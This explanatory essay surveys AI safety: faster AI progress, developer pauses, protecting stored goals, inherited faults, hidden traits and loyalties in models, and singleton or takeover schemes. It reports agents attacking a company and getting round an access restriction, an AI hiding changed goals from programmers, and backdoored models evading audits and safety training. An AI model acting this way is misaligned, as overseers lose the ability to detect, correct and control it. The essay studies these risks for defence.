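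A threshold helps only if people learn in time that they have crossed it. Nearly four months passed between the mid-July models and METR's review of them. At twice the old pace, that is enough time for what used to be nearly eight months of progress. Unlike Yudkowsky's threshold, Anthropic's does not automatically stop development when it is crossed. Rodriguez explains that the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal, and to be monitoring all its internal AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold.

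A doubling doesn't have to lead to a runaway takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable AI adds to the total research effort, which then produces more capable AI. He took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence of an intelligence explosion afterwards. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still prevent the extra work from producing much extra progress. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

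### OpenAI's pauses and a proposed common limit

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, after a group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September it announced a wider pause, after an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access. People decided on both pauses after something had gone wrong, whereas Yudkowsky's counter would stop the AI because too much had changed, even if nobody had noticed a fault.

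Developers can try to do the checking in advance by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case for training would make the same kind of argument about a training run, so the developer would have to justify continuing rather than carry on until it found a reason to stop. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that by the time anyone first uses the most capable new models, developers should have agreed on how to challenge one another's safety cases for them.

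Pachocki also proposed a common limit on development, which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone could be a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37 to 47 per cent between 0.99 and 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

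Such a limit would fix one fault in the improvements counter, because it measures how good a model has become rather than how many changes went into it. But it would still miss some kinds of progress. Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, and that developers use different test data. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite nearly three years of progress between them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed almost all of that progress.

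### Whether one developer can slow down alone

Pachocki's limit would bind every developer, as would the slowdown that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic has acted alone on outside scrutiny, and Mother Jones reports that it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But METR estimates that in October, a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic was still developing its models at about twice the old pace.

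The argument against slowing alone is that other developers would carry on. A less careful developer might build the most capable AI first, and the careful one's extra checking would be wasted. But a developer gains little by being first with an AI that goes wrong, and one with a lead can use it for checking. If two companies start level and one makes two years' progress in a year while the other makes one, the faster company could then pause development for a year before the other caught up. This works only if the slower company doesn't speed up or steal the leader's models.

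A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Let r be the probability that a developer's AI causes a catastrophe if it doesn't pause, and r′ the lower probability if it does. Let s be the probability that a rival's AI causes one, and c the chance that the rival overtakes during the pause. If only the leading AI matters, pausing is safer when

(1 − c)r′ + cs < r.

If r is 20 per cent, r′ is 5 per cent and s is 40 per cent, pausing is safer as long as the rival's chance of overtaking is below about 43 per cent. If s is also 20 per cent, pausing is safer unless the rival is certain to overtake. A developer that refuses on safety grounds to slow down alone must therefore believe that its rivals are more dangerous than it would be if it didn't pause. Several developers may believe this about one another, but they can't all be right.

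The calculation leaves out how the rival responds. It might slow down too, or it might hurry to catch up. An agreement would reduce the danger of it hurrying, and in June Anthropic called for a global mechanism for slowing or pausing that others could verify. Verification would be difficult now. CSET notes that outside evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, so a developer that broke the agreement might be able to hide it for some time.

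## Protecting stored goals from damage, tampering and inherited faults

Radiation, a careless technician or a thief can change the pattern in memory that holds an AI's goals, whether its builders wrote the goals as a sentence or trained them into a network. Faults can also enter through the data that the AI or its successor learns from. Ordinary computing has good defences against random damage and fairly good ones against thieves, but faults that enter through learning are much harder to keep out.

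### The flight recorder

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" in case a mature AI's goals go wrong and nobody notices. Such an AI would probably realise that its programmers would try to stop it, so its best plan might be to keep acting Friendly and hide the change until it was too powerful to stop. If nobody was watching when it formed that plan, it could seem normal afterwards.

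The recorder stores every input to the AI, including keystrokes and changes to the source code, with the time to the nearest tick of the processor's clock. If the hardware is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same results, investigators can replay the inputs from the start and reconstruct the AI's exact state at any point.

With a recorder, programmers could replay the AI's whole life to check that no input or code change had reached it except those on record. Even a single bit flipped by radiation would show up as a mismatch. They could also search its past states for the moment when it decided to hide something. To stay hidden, the AI would have to fool every tool that people might build later, as well as the tools its programmers had at the time. Without a recorder, it would have to fool only the current tools, and it could improve its disguise as they improved.

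Yudkowsky wanted a write-once, read-many record that people could read as often as they needed but that neither the AI nor the on-site staff could alter. The recorder should capture incoming data before it reaches anything the AI controls. People would have to write the tools for analysing the record without the AI's help, because an AI with something to hide could sabotage them. The recorder also has to run from the beginning, since an earlier AI without one might have passed a hidden fault to the present AI.

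A full replay takes as much computation as the AI has used since it started running, so replaying a three-year project could take three years. Snapshots reduce the work, because investigators can replay only the time between two of them. Even so, Yudkowsky thought that only very large and well-funded projects could afford a full recorder. Large neural networks are also harder to replay exactly, because they are often not deterministic. Chips working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding.

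He also described a "poor man's flight recorder", which the AI would help to build. The recorder would summarise the AI's thoughts in readable form and write them to a record the AI couldn't alter. This works only if an intention to hide something appears in the summaries, in a form people recognise, before the AI can act on it. Laboratories that monitor a language model's written reasoning depend on much the same conditions.

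If investigators can still stop the AI, a recorder helps them find out when the fault began, and therefore which saved copy is safe to restore, but it does not prevent failures.

### Copies and repair

Accidental damage is the easiest of these problems. In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make it possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly. Institutions run by such AI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This would allow lock-in, where people can no longer change some values or institutions from within.

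"AGI and Lock-in", published by the research organisation Forethought, starts with how much detail about their values people could store. Writing preserves too little detail to settle new questions. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. But a digital mind that had discussed its makers' values with them at length could answer questions they never considered, and people could store that mind like any other file.

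The simplest way to protect a file is to keep several copies and let them vote. Suppose that each copy of an AI's goals has a 0.001 chance of corruption in any period. At the end of each period, a repair program compares the copies and overwrites any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the vote fails if two or three of them become corrupt in the same period. The chance of this is

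3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. With five copies, three have to fail together, and with seven copies, four do.

| Copies | Chance that the vote fails in one period | Chance that the goals survive a billion periods | The same, with a one-in-a-billion fault that hits every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in a million | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 59,000 |
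| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 96.6% | 35.5% |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10 trillion | 99.99% | 36.8% |

If the program repairs the copies once a day, a billion periods last about 2.7 million years. Over that time, a program with five copies would almost certainly lose the goals, while one with seven would probably keep them.

Regular repair is essential. Without it, each copy has a 63 per cent chance of being corrupt after 1,000 periods. The chance that corrupt copies outnumber intact ones would then be 69 per cent with three copies and 77 per cent with seven, so adding copies would make the vote less reliable.

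Error-correcting codes can protect a file using less space than whole copies. They add extra bits that let a program restore damaged ones. For long files and independent errors, a suitable code can make the chance of a mistake as small as required, while the extra storage stays a fixed proportion of the file. A similar vote helps correct mistakes in calculation. Several machines carry out each step, and the next step uses the most common answer. The hardware needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a trillion steps need about twice as much per step as a million.

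If information is also stored on other continents, those copies would survive an earthquake that destroyed every machine in one building, and the owners would notice and replace the missing copy. Finnveden and colleagues concluded that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy the information.

### One fault in every copy

These calculations assume that errors are independent. The last column of the table adds a fault that has a one-in-a-billion chance per period of corrupting all the copies at once. The goals then have at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving a billion periods, however many copies there are. The builders can improve on that only by making the shared fault rarer.

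Shared faults can be ordinary. In an online discussion of very long-term storage, Finnveden noted that error correction won't help if an entire magnetic hard drive loses its magnetism, and drives of the same type and age may all do so at about the same time. The repair program is another weak point, because it has permission to overwrite every copy. A bug in it, or an intruder who controls it, could replace the goals in every copy in a single period. The goals may also have been wrong before they were copied. If the builders of the tree-growing AI wrote "trunks" when they meant "living trees", all seven copies will contain that mistake.

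Builders can store copies on different media in different places and use repair programs written by separate teams. Each measure removes one way for a single cause to damage all the copies, but none helps with a mistake in the original.

These defences also do not stop an AI's goals from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledged that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. If an AI's goals are mixed in with its knowledge, learning new facts may shift the goals even when the computer makes no errors. The repair program would then preserve the shifted goals. They suggested that institutions could frequently reset their AIs to a tested state and have older, less-informed versions supervise newer ones. But a reset discards what the AI has learned, so an AI that relied on frequent resets could hardly improve itself.

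### Signed goals

Voting is a weak defence against an attacker, who needs to alter only four of seven copies to win the vote. A better defence is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good method nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The builders can keep the correct hash somewhere safe and have the AI's start-up program reject any goal file whose hash doesn't match.

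An attacker who can reach both the file and the hash could replace both. To prevent this, the builders can add a digital signature, made from the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it. The attacker can still destroy the file but can't substitute a false one that passes the check. Signatures also let the system identify a good copy without a vote. In the example with seven copies, one intact copy would be enough, and if the copies fail independently, the chance of losing all seven in one period is 1 in 10^21.

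A signature is evidence of who approved a goal file, but that person may have been wrong to approve it. An attacker may also steal the key, deceive its owner or replace the program that checks signatures. Someone could also reinstall an old goal file that the builders have since corrected. Its signature would still be valid, so the check must also cover the version number.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) sketches how a self-improving agent might use such signatures. (The "personal singularity" of the title is a person's gradual improvement with the help of AI, not the Singularity discussed here.) Each agent would have a signed goal contract and keep its current goals in a stack. It could propose changes to itself, but separate services would hold the signed rules, the hidden tests, the shutdown mechanism and a log that reveals any tampering.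 If a rule was missing or the log incomplete, the system would refuse to act. Yang reports no working version, so it is unknown how well the design would withstand a capable agent trying to get round it.

Signing suits a written rule better than values spread through a neural network's parameters, or weights. Builders can sign a file of weights, and the check will detect one altered number among billions. But every legitimate round of training also changes the weights, so the old signature stops matching and somebody has to approve the new file. Someone approving a new version of a written rule can compare it with the old one line by line. Nobody can read a model's values from its weights like this, so a signature on them shows only that the file is the one the builders tested.

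A laboratory might give a trained AI a signed rule to follow. The signature would protect the rule's text, but the AI could follow the rule less faithfully after its next round of training. Even if the text is intact, the rule can lose its intended meaning when the AI's model of the world changes.

### Faults that pass to successors

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a hidden fault in a compiler, a program that turns source code into software that can run. The faulty compiler would insert a secret way in whenever it compiled a certain program. It would also insert the fault into any new version of itself, even if that version's source code was clean, so checking every line of the code would not reveal the fault.

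In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether self-modifying coding agents could carry a fault forward in a similar way. They used SICA, Hyperagents and a modified version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, all described earlier. After evolving on tasks that the researchers had tampered with, the agents wrote code that skipped a standard check on a website's identity, even on ordinary tasks where the original agents had written safe code.

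The researchers then took one affected agent from each system and let it keep evolving on other tasks. Afterwards they counted how many of 30 solutions to ordinary tasks still had the flaw.

| System | After clean tasks | After general security tasks | After tasks designed to remove this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 |

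The clean tasks didn't help because code with the flaw still passed them, so the agents had no reason to change it. Only tasks written by people who already knew about the flaw made much difference. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the faulty instruction completely. SICA kept a milder version of it, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its faulty tool alongside a safe one.

Review inside the system also failed. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers approved the change. In one run, the agent identified the instruction as bad security practice and proposed softening it. The reviewers asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed as it was. In another trial, Roesner and Kohno added a reviewer that checked only for security problems. It approved the first unsafe change and rejected the next.

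The attack failed with some models, and it succeeded on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers had changed the machine's own instructions. The experiment had one affected agent per system, so it can't establish how often such a fault would last. But it shows that builders can't rely on later improvement to remove a fault. Restoring a version from before the fault is safer if they have kept one and know when the fault appeared, which is what a flight recorder is for.

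Pu and colleagues point out that a successor can inherit poisoned memories and private information as well as instructions.

### Traits hidden in training data

The faulty instructions in those agents were in plain English, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through data in which people can see no sign of it. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A "teacher" model with instructions to love cats continued lists of random numbers, and a filter removed everything except properly formatted numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes acquired the teacher's liking for cats.

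An AI may well generate the training data for its successor. If its traits can pass to the successor even through lists of numbers, the builders can't make the data safe just by removing everything that looks objectionable. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that traits also passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, and that the effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the trait as when the text was unrelated.

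In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained only on numbers produced by the previous generation. When asked to choose an animal, the original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the first generation and 21.1 per cent by the tenth. After the first generation, it fell by an average of about a tenth of its previous value each generation. The untreated base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

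Behaviour did not always reveal the trait. When the researchers removed the standing instructions that the models had trained under, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but a measurement of the models' internal activity still showed a trace of the preference on every question. A gate that tested only behaviour without those instructions would have passed these models as free of the trait.

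The same figures are also discouraging for someone trying to preserve good values, because a trait present in every answer at the start appeared in only about a fifth by the end. Unplanned transmission through training data is therefore too persistent for builders to ignore, but far too unreliable to carry an AI's intended goals. The rate of decline may not be typical, because the researchers chose two of their three starting models for the large amount of usable data they produced.

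Several results suggest that the danger is limited. Cloud's team found that the effect required the teacher and student to be copies of the same base model or to behave very similarly. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they retrained all of a student's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, which uses less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect also depended heavily on context. In one case, the student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers under the standing instructions it had trained with, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with about 9 per cent before training.

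Nief and colleagues concluded that this is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. But it can transmit harmful traits as well as harmless ones such as a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and of a tendency to hack, although these effects were also sensitive to the exact set-up.

Research on detection is at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that identified and blocked hidden traits without making the student worse at its task. Data attribution tries to trace a model's behaviour to training examples, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that it does not reliably filter out these traits. A simpler precaution is to record which model produced each piece of data and to test that model directly, since its unwanted traits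 are likely to be stronger than its student's.

### Hidden loyalties

An insider at a laboratory has an easier route than an outside attacker, because the insider already has access to the training data and perhaps the authority to sign the finished model. The insider could train a model to work secretly for one person or group and behave normally the rest of the time, and all its hashes and signatures would be valid.

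In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of this kind to see whether auditors could detect them. Each model favoured a particular politician in a narrow range of conversations, to the point of encouraging harmful acts. This happened in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it and in no more than 2.5 per cent of similar conversations not meant to.

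Auditors who could only talk to the models did badly. The researchers tried five questioning techniques, with 30 attempts per technique on each model. None succeeded unless the auditors knew who the beneficiary was, even if they knew when the loyalty appeared. When they knew the beneficiary, the best success rate was 17 per cent. An automated auditor that knew both facts elicited the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its attempts. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of attempts even before the researchers had trained any loyalty into it, so its answers were weak evidence of a trained loyalty.

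Checking the training data worked better. A language model that rated each conversation for suspicious content could pick out planted examples even when they made up about 3 per cent of the data, though with more false alarms than at higher proportions. Inspecting a model's internal workings may also help. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Marks and colleagues, in which auditors with this access found some hidden objectives that direct questioning had missed. They also cite a simple internal test that detected planted backdoors, but nobody knows whether it would work on a model that had learned to evade it. Further safety training is unreliable, because Hubinger and colleagues found that it can leave a backdoor in place or teach the model to hide it.

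The most useful evidence of tampering is in the training data, which a disloyal insider may be able to edit or delete. A laboratory could keep that data in a write-once record outside the control of the team that trains the model, so that investigators could re-examine it with better tools. It could also require two people to approve every change, as some militaries require two operators for a nuclear launch. That would stop one disloyal employee, but not two who cooperate, or a laboratory head whose orders both approvers follow.

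## Defending the outcome against rival powers

An AI with good goals, intact code and honest builders could still lose to another power. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that if superintelligences kept arriving, one would eventually attack the rest or abuse the minds in its care. He thought a Friendly AI would probably respond by putting one system in charge of the Solar System.

### If superintelligences keep arriving

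In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, most people are minds running on computers. They live in communities called polises, each perhaps a few metres across and home to trillions. Everyone is free, immortal and rich, and the polises are at peace with each other. Yudkowsky objected that a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

Yudkowsky imagined how such a world might come about. Each AI that passes the human level becomes the operating system of its own polis, so people can choose a definition of Friendliness and live under it. Most of these AIs are good, but a few shut themselves off and do evil in private. Eventually one attacks and takes over everyone not already defended by another superintelligence. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up.

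He gave no odds, but the image suggests 1 in 52. If each new AI independently has that chance of being an aggressor, the chance that none of the first 52 is one is

(51/52)^52 ≈ 0.36.

If each new rival power has about a 2 per cent chance of overturning the outcome, the outcome has an 82 per cent chance of surviving 10 arrivals and about a 1 per cent chance of surviving 240. The same compounding makes a small risk in each rewrite of the AI dangerous over many rewrites.

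As with rewrites, the risks may not be independent. If every developer used the same method, a flaw in it could make all the AIs aggressors. Developers may also learn from earlier AIs, or get help from them. If the risk fell by 10 per cent with each arrival, the chance of never seeing an aggressor would be about 82 per cent, even if new AIs kept arriving forever.

The argument also assumes that attack beats defence. If only one aggressor in ten could defeat its neighbours, the chance of getting through 52 arrivals without a conquest would rise to 90 per cent. But Yudkowsky thought strong defences would create an even worse moral problem, which he called the "hell polis". Its rulers could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could break in to stop them.

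### The Sysop

Yudkowsky's proposed remedy was the Sysop (short for "system operator"), a superintelligence that would act as the operating system for the Solar System and later for all of human space. It would let people do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, as long as they didn't coerce anyone. Someone who tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

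Communities could run under their own rules on top of the Sysop, but none could create a mind in order to abuse it. If some people stayed on Earth and lived as people do now, the Sysop would still watch them unobtrusively, in case one of them used a home computer to build an AI that could suffer, and then tormented it.

Yudkowsky also considered giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System. If the Sysop redivided everything whenever a new person appeared, someone could copy himself until everybody was poor. He suggested that anyone creating a new citizen should have to provide enough matter and energy for that citizen to live on.

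To enforce even a rule against coercion, the Sysop would need to be able to inspect every computer. It would also need a definition of coercion, which may be as hard to write as a definition of consent. The Sysop would permit abuse if the definition was too narrow. If the definition was too broad, the Sysop would forbid much of ordinary life, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule it.

The programmers were not supposed to choose this arrangement. In Yudkowsky's design, the Sysop is only a subgoal, which the AI would adopt if it expected good results. He listed claims that would count against it if they proved true:

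- aggressors and hell polises are not real dangers, or a Sysop would not prevent them;
- no single entity can be trusted with power;
- it is unsafe to depend on one system for everything;
- it is wrong to impose any one underlying moral rule on everybody;
- people who hate living under a Sysop would suffer more frustration in total than the inhabitants of hell polises.

Yudkowsky described the last four claims as factual. This is reasonable for the claims about trust and safety, which evidence could support or undermine. But two people could agree on every prediction and still disagree over the claim about imposing a moral rule.

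He himself thought a Friendly AI should gain as much power as possible, as fast as possible. People tend to abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for doing so, and he saw no reason to expect the same of minds in general. He made this conclusion conditional on that belief being correct, and wanted the AI to be able to decide against taking power. But if the AI overestimated the danger from rivals, it might take over the Solar System for no good reason.

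### Other ways to contain a rival

The Sysop is one kind of singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Either a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. A singleton might not even have a ruler. Suppose that people who follow a certain moral code give preferential treatment to others who follow it. If enough people join and can detect cheats, it may eventually be in everyone's interest to follow the code.

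All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But they have no outside competitors to correct them. When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, others may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and better ideas may come in from abroad. Bostrom pointed out that none of this would help under a bad singleton, which might also be permanently stable.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a temporary guardian, an AI Nanny with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, becoming more intelligent quickly, or doing anything that a large majority would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would hand control to a more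 intelligent AI, and until then people could work out what kind of Singularity they wanted. A later version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

Goertzel argued that halting technology is infeasible, and that small groups can do more and more damage with it while becoming harder to monitor. He also thought a Nanny AI would be much easier to build than an AI that kept its goals through radical self-improvement. According to the reference article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed, because they thought a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

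Goertzel's proposal avoids the difficult problem of approving a long line of successors, because the AI hardly changes. But its builders would still have to specify the right goals and keep them open to correction. Goertzel would have the Nanny consider suggestions that it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it might misunderstand this instruction too. The problem of successors returns after 200 years, when the Nanny has to hand the world to an AI more intelligent than itself. Even at the start, Goertzel's "mildly superhuman" Nanny might be as far above people as people are above apes, which would make its mistakes hard to notice.

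Several powers could instead keep one another in check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a version of this for present-day states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project, perhaps with a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. The threat of sabotage could deter such an attempt if rivals would notice it in time. It would not protect people from abuse by their own government.

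In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how well a world of many powers would work. Yudkowsky expected its members to waste enormous resources on defence and on racing to seize more of space. Hanson pointed out that people already cooperate on a very large scale. They dislike risk, they mostly want resources that fighting would destroy, and they have institutions that enforce property rights. It is less certain that AIs would respect those institutions, particularly if they no longer needed anything from people.

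States could also agree to limit AI development and check each other's compliance. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors could detect forbidden training runs by monitoring the specialised chips that large runs require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. A state that cheated would have to evade all of them, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Limits on chips would also become less effective if developers learned to train dangerous systems with fewer chips.

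These arrangements differ most in what they have to detect and stop.

| Arrangement | What it has to detect | What it has to be able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Coercion anywhere, even inside a private computer | Every act of coercion |
| Singleton in general | Threats to its position and breaches of its basic rules | Any rival or rebellion |
| AI Nanny | Attempts to build a more capable AI or another dangerous technology | Those attempts, before they succeed |
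| Balance among several powers | Attacks and secret bids for dominance | The strongest likely aggressor and its allies |
| Agreement with verification | Forbidden training runs and hidden chips | A cheat, before it gains a decisive lead |

Only the Sysop is designed to prevent hell polises, and it needs by far the most intrusive surveillance. An agreement needs much less surveillance, because large data centres are easier to find than cruelty inside a computer. But an agreement works by keeping dangerous AIs from arising, so it is of little use once several exist.

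### Whether one project could get that far ahead

A single project can set up a Sysop or a Nanny without anyone's permission only if it gains an overwhelming lead, which Hanson doubted would happen. He imagined a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can dominate most industries. He thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart saw in 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

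Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead a winner gets. The lead tends to be smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards, or they depend on one another's products, and larger when success depends on a few crucial design choices. He expected groups that shared content to beat a project working alone, because an AI would need a great deal of learned content as well as a good design.

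Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had improved too little of what made his team productive. A self-improving AI could redesign the mind doing the work. Human brains are closely related to chimpanzee brains, yet only people dominate the planet. He also thought that AIs with different designs would struggle to trade what they had learned, because each would store it in a form the others couldn't use.

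Hanson objected to the size of the jump. He understood the claim to be that an AI would grow by more than 20 orders of magnitude in about a week, far more than most specialists would estimate. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, followed by an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology.

The disagreement matters because a lead measured in months can be small or enormous. Suppose two projects follow the same path and one is three months ahead. The leader's advantage in capability is

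2^(lead ÷ doubling time).

A leader three months ahead of its rival is 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 8 times as capable if it doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. The rival can catch up only if the leader slows down or the leader's methods leak.

The language models of 2026 support Hanson on one point, because they have shared far more than Yudkowsky expected of AIs in 2008. Most use the same basic design and learn from overlapping text, and one model can learn from another's answers. But companies keep many of their methods secret, and AI now does part of their research. If that research made each company's next model much better before anyone could copy the last, Hanson's evidence from ordinary industries would no longer be a good guide.

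Hanson also objected that a team that announces a plan for its AI to take over the world may provoke a serious conflict, even if the AI could not do it. In a comment on *What I Think, If Not Why*, he said that many people would see the attempt as an act of war, however generous the AI's goals were. Yudkowsky thought this unfair, because he wanted the AI to act on the wishes of all humanity rather than his own. He hoped that a superintelligence would set up better rules, fade into the background and vanish when nobody needed it, although he would not program even that preference into it.

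Hanson pointed out that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but not unprecedented. A secret project might avoid an attack, but the public would have no say in what it built and would have to take the result on trust.

### Who controls the first system

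Hibbard's 2003 criticism of the Singularity Institute centred on this political problem. The Institute trusted leading researchers to make AI Friendly and expected any rules from the US Congress to be unworkable. Hibbard replied that employers, rather than the researchers themselves, would choose the values of the most powerful AIs. Companies would choose profit, and governments would choose political and military power.

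A researcher with good intentions might make the breakthrough, but a wealthy organisation could hire the researcher, buy the idea or read about it in a journal. A government could seize the work and forbid publication. The most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not on a researcher's $5,000 machine. Hibbard therefore wanted a public movement strong enough to force governments to regulate AI, with an agency to monitor its development.

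His forecast about ownership has held up well, since large companies own the computers that run the most capable AIs. Regulation is a less complete answer than he suggested, because a law that restrains a company may not restrain the government that enforces it and does not bind a foreign rival. Restraining a government calls for courts and legislatures that can overrule its leader, and restraining a foreign rival calls for agreements that other countries can verify.

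*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the danger that leaders could use AI to seize power. Seizing a country today requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI could do those jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone else's consent. Davidson and colleagues were most concerned about AI workforces loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties that auditors miss, and exclusive access to AI that is very good at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

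They recommended that developers build AIs that refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders audit them and give several parties access to the most powerful capabilities. This last measure conflicts with the card argument, in which each additional power adds to the chance that one of them is an aggressor. One way to reduce the conflict is to divide control over a single system so that no one can use it alone. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky mentioned an operating system that would obey an 80 per cent majority of the population.

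Even a voting system would need protection. Someone who could copy his own mind might create his own majority, so the system would need rules about who counts as a voter. A small group could also corrupt the AI before the first vote. An AI with no ambitions of its own could still serve a person who had them, so Yudkowsky's argument that AIs lack the human tendency to abuse power doesn't rule this out.

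### Whether attack beats defence

Yudkowsky observed that attack had become far stronger than defence in the twentieth century, since no shield could survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. He concluded only that "It could go either way" with the most advanced technology possible.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that extra investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender of equal skill search for them separately. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

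| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of flaws the attacker can use | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides get better at finding flaws in a program, the attacker benefits until each side finds half of them, and after that the defender benefits. But the attacker needs only one flaw, so the defender is fairly safe only when its search is almost perfect. The defender can improve its chances by searching before it releases the program, but it can lose them by installing repairs slowly.

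Andrew Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (CSET, 2025) finds no single answer to whether AI will favour attackers or defenders of computer systems in the near future. AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and defenders can act to improve their odds. This conclusion is sensible for existing networks, but it is weak evidence about superintelligences.

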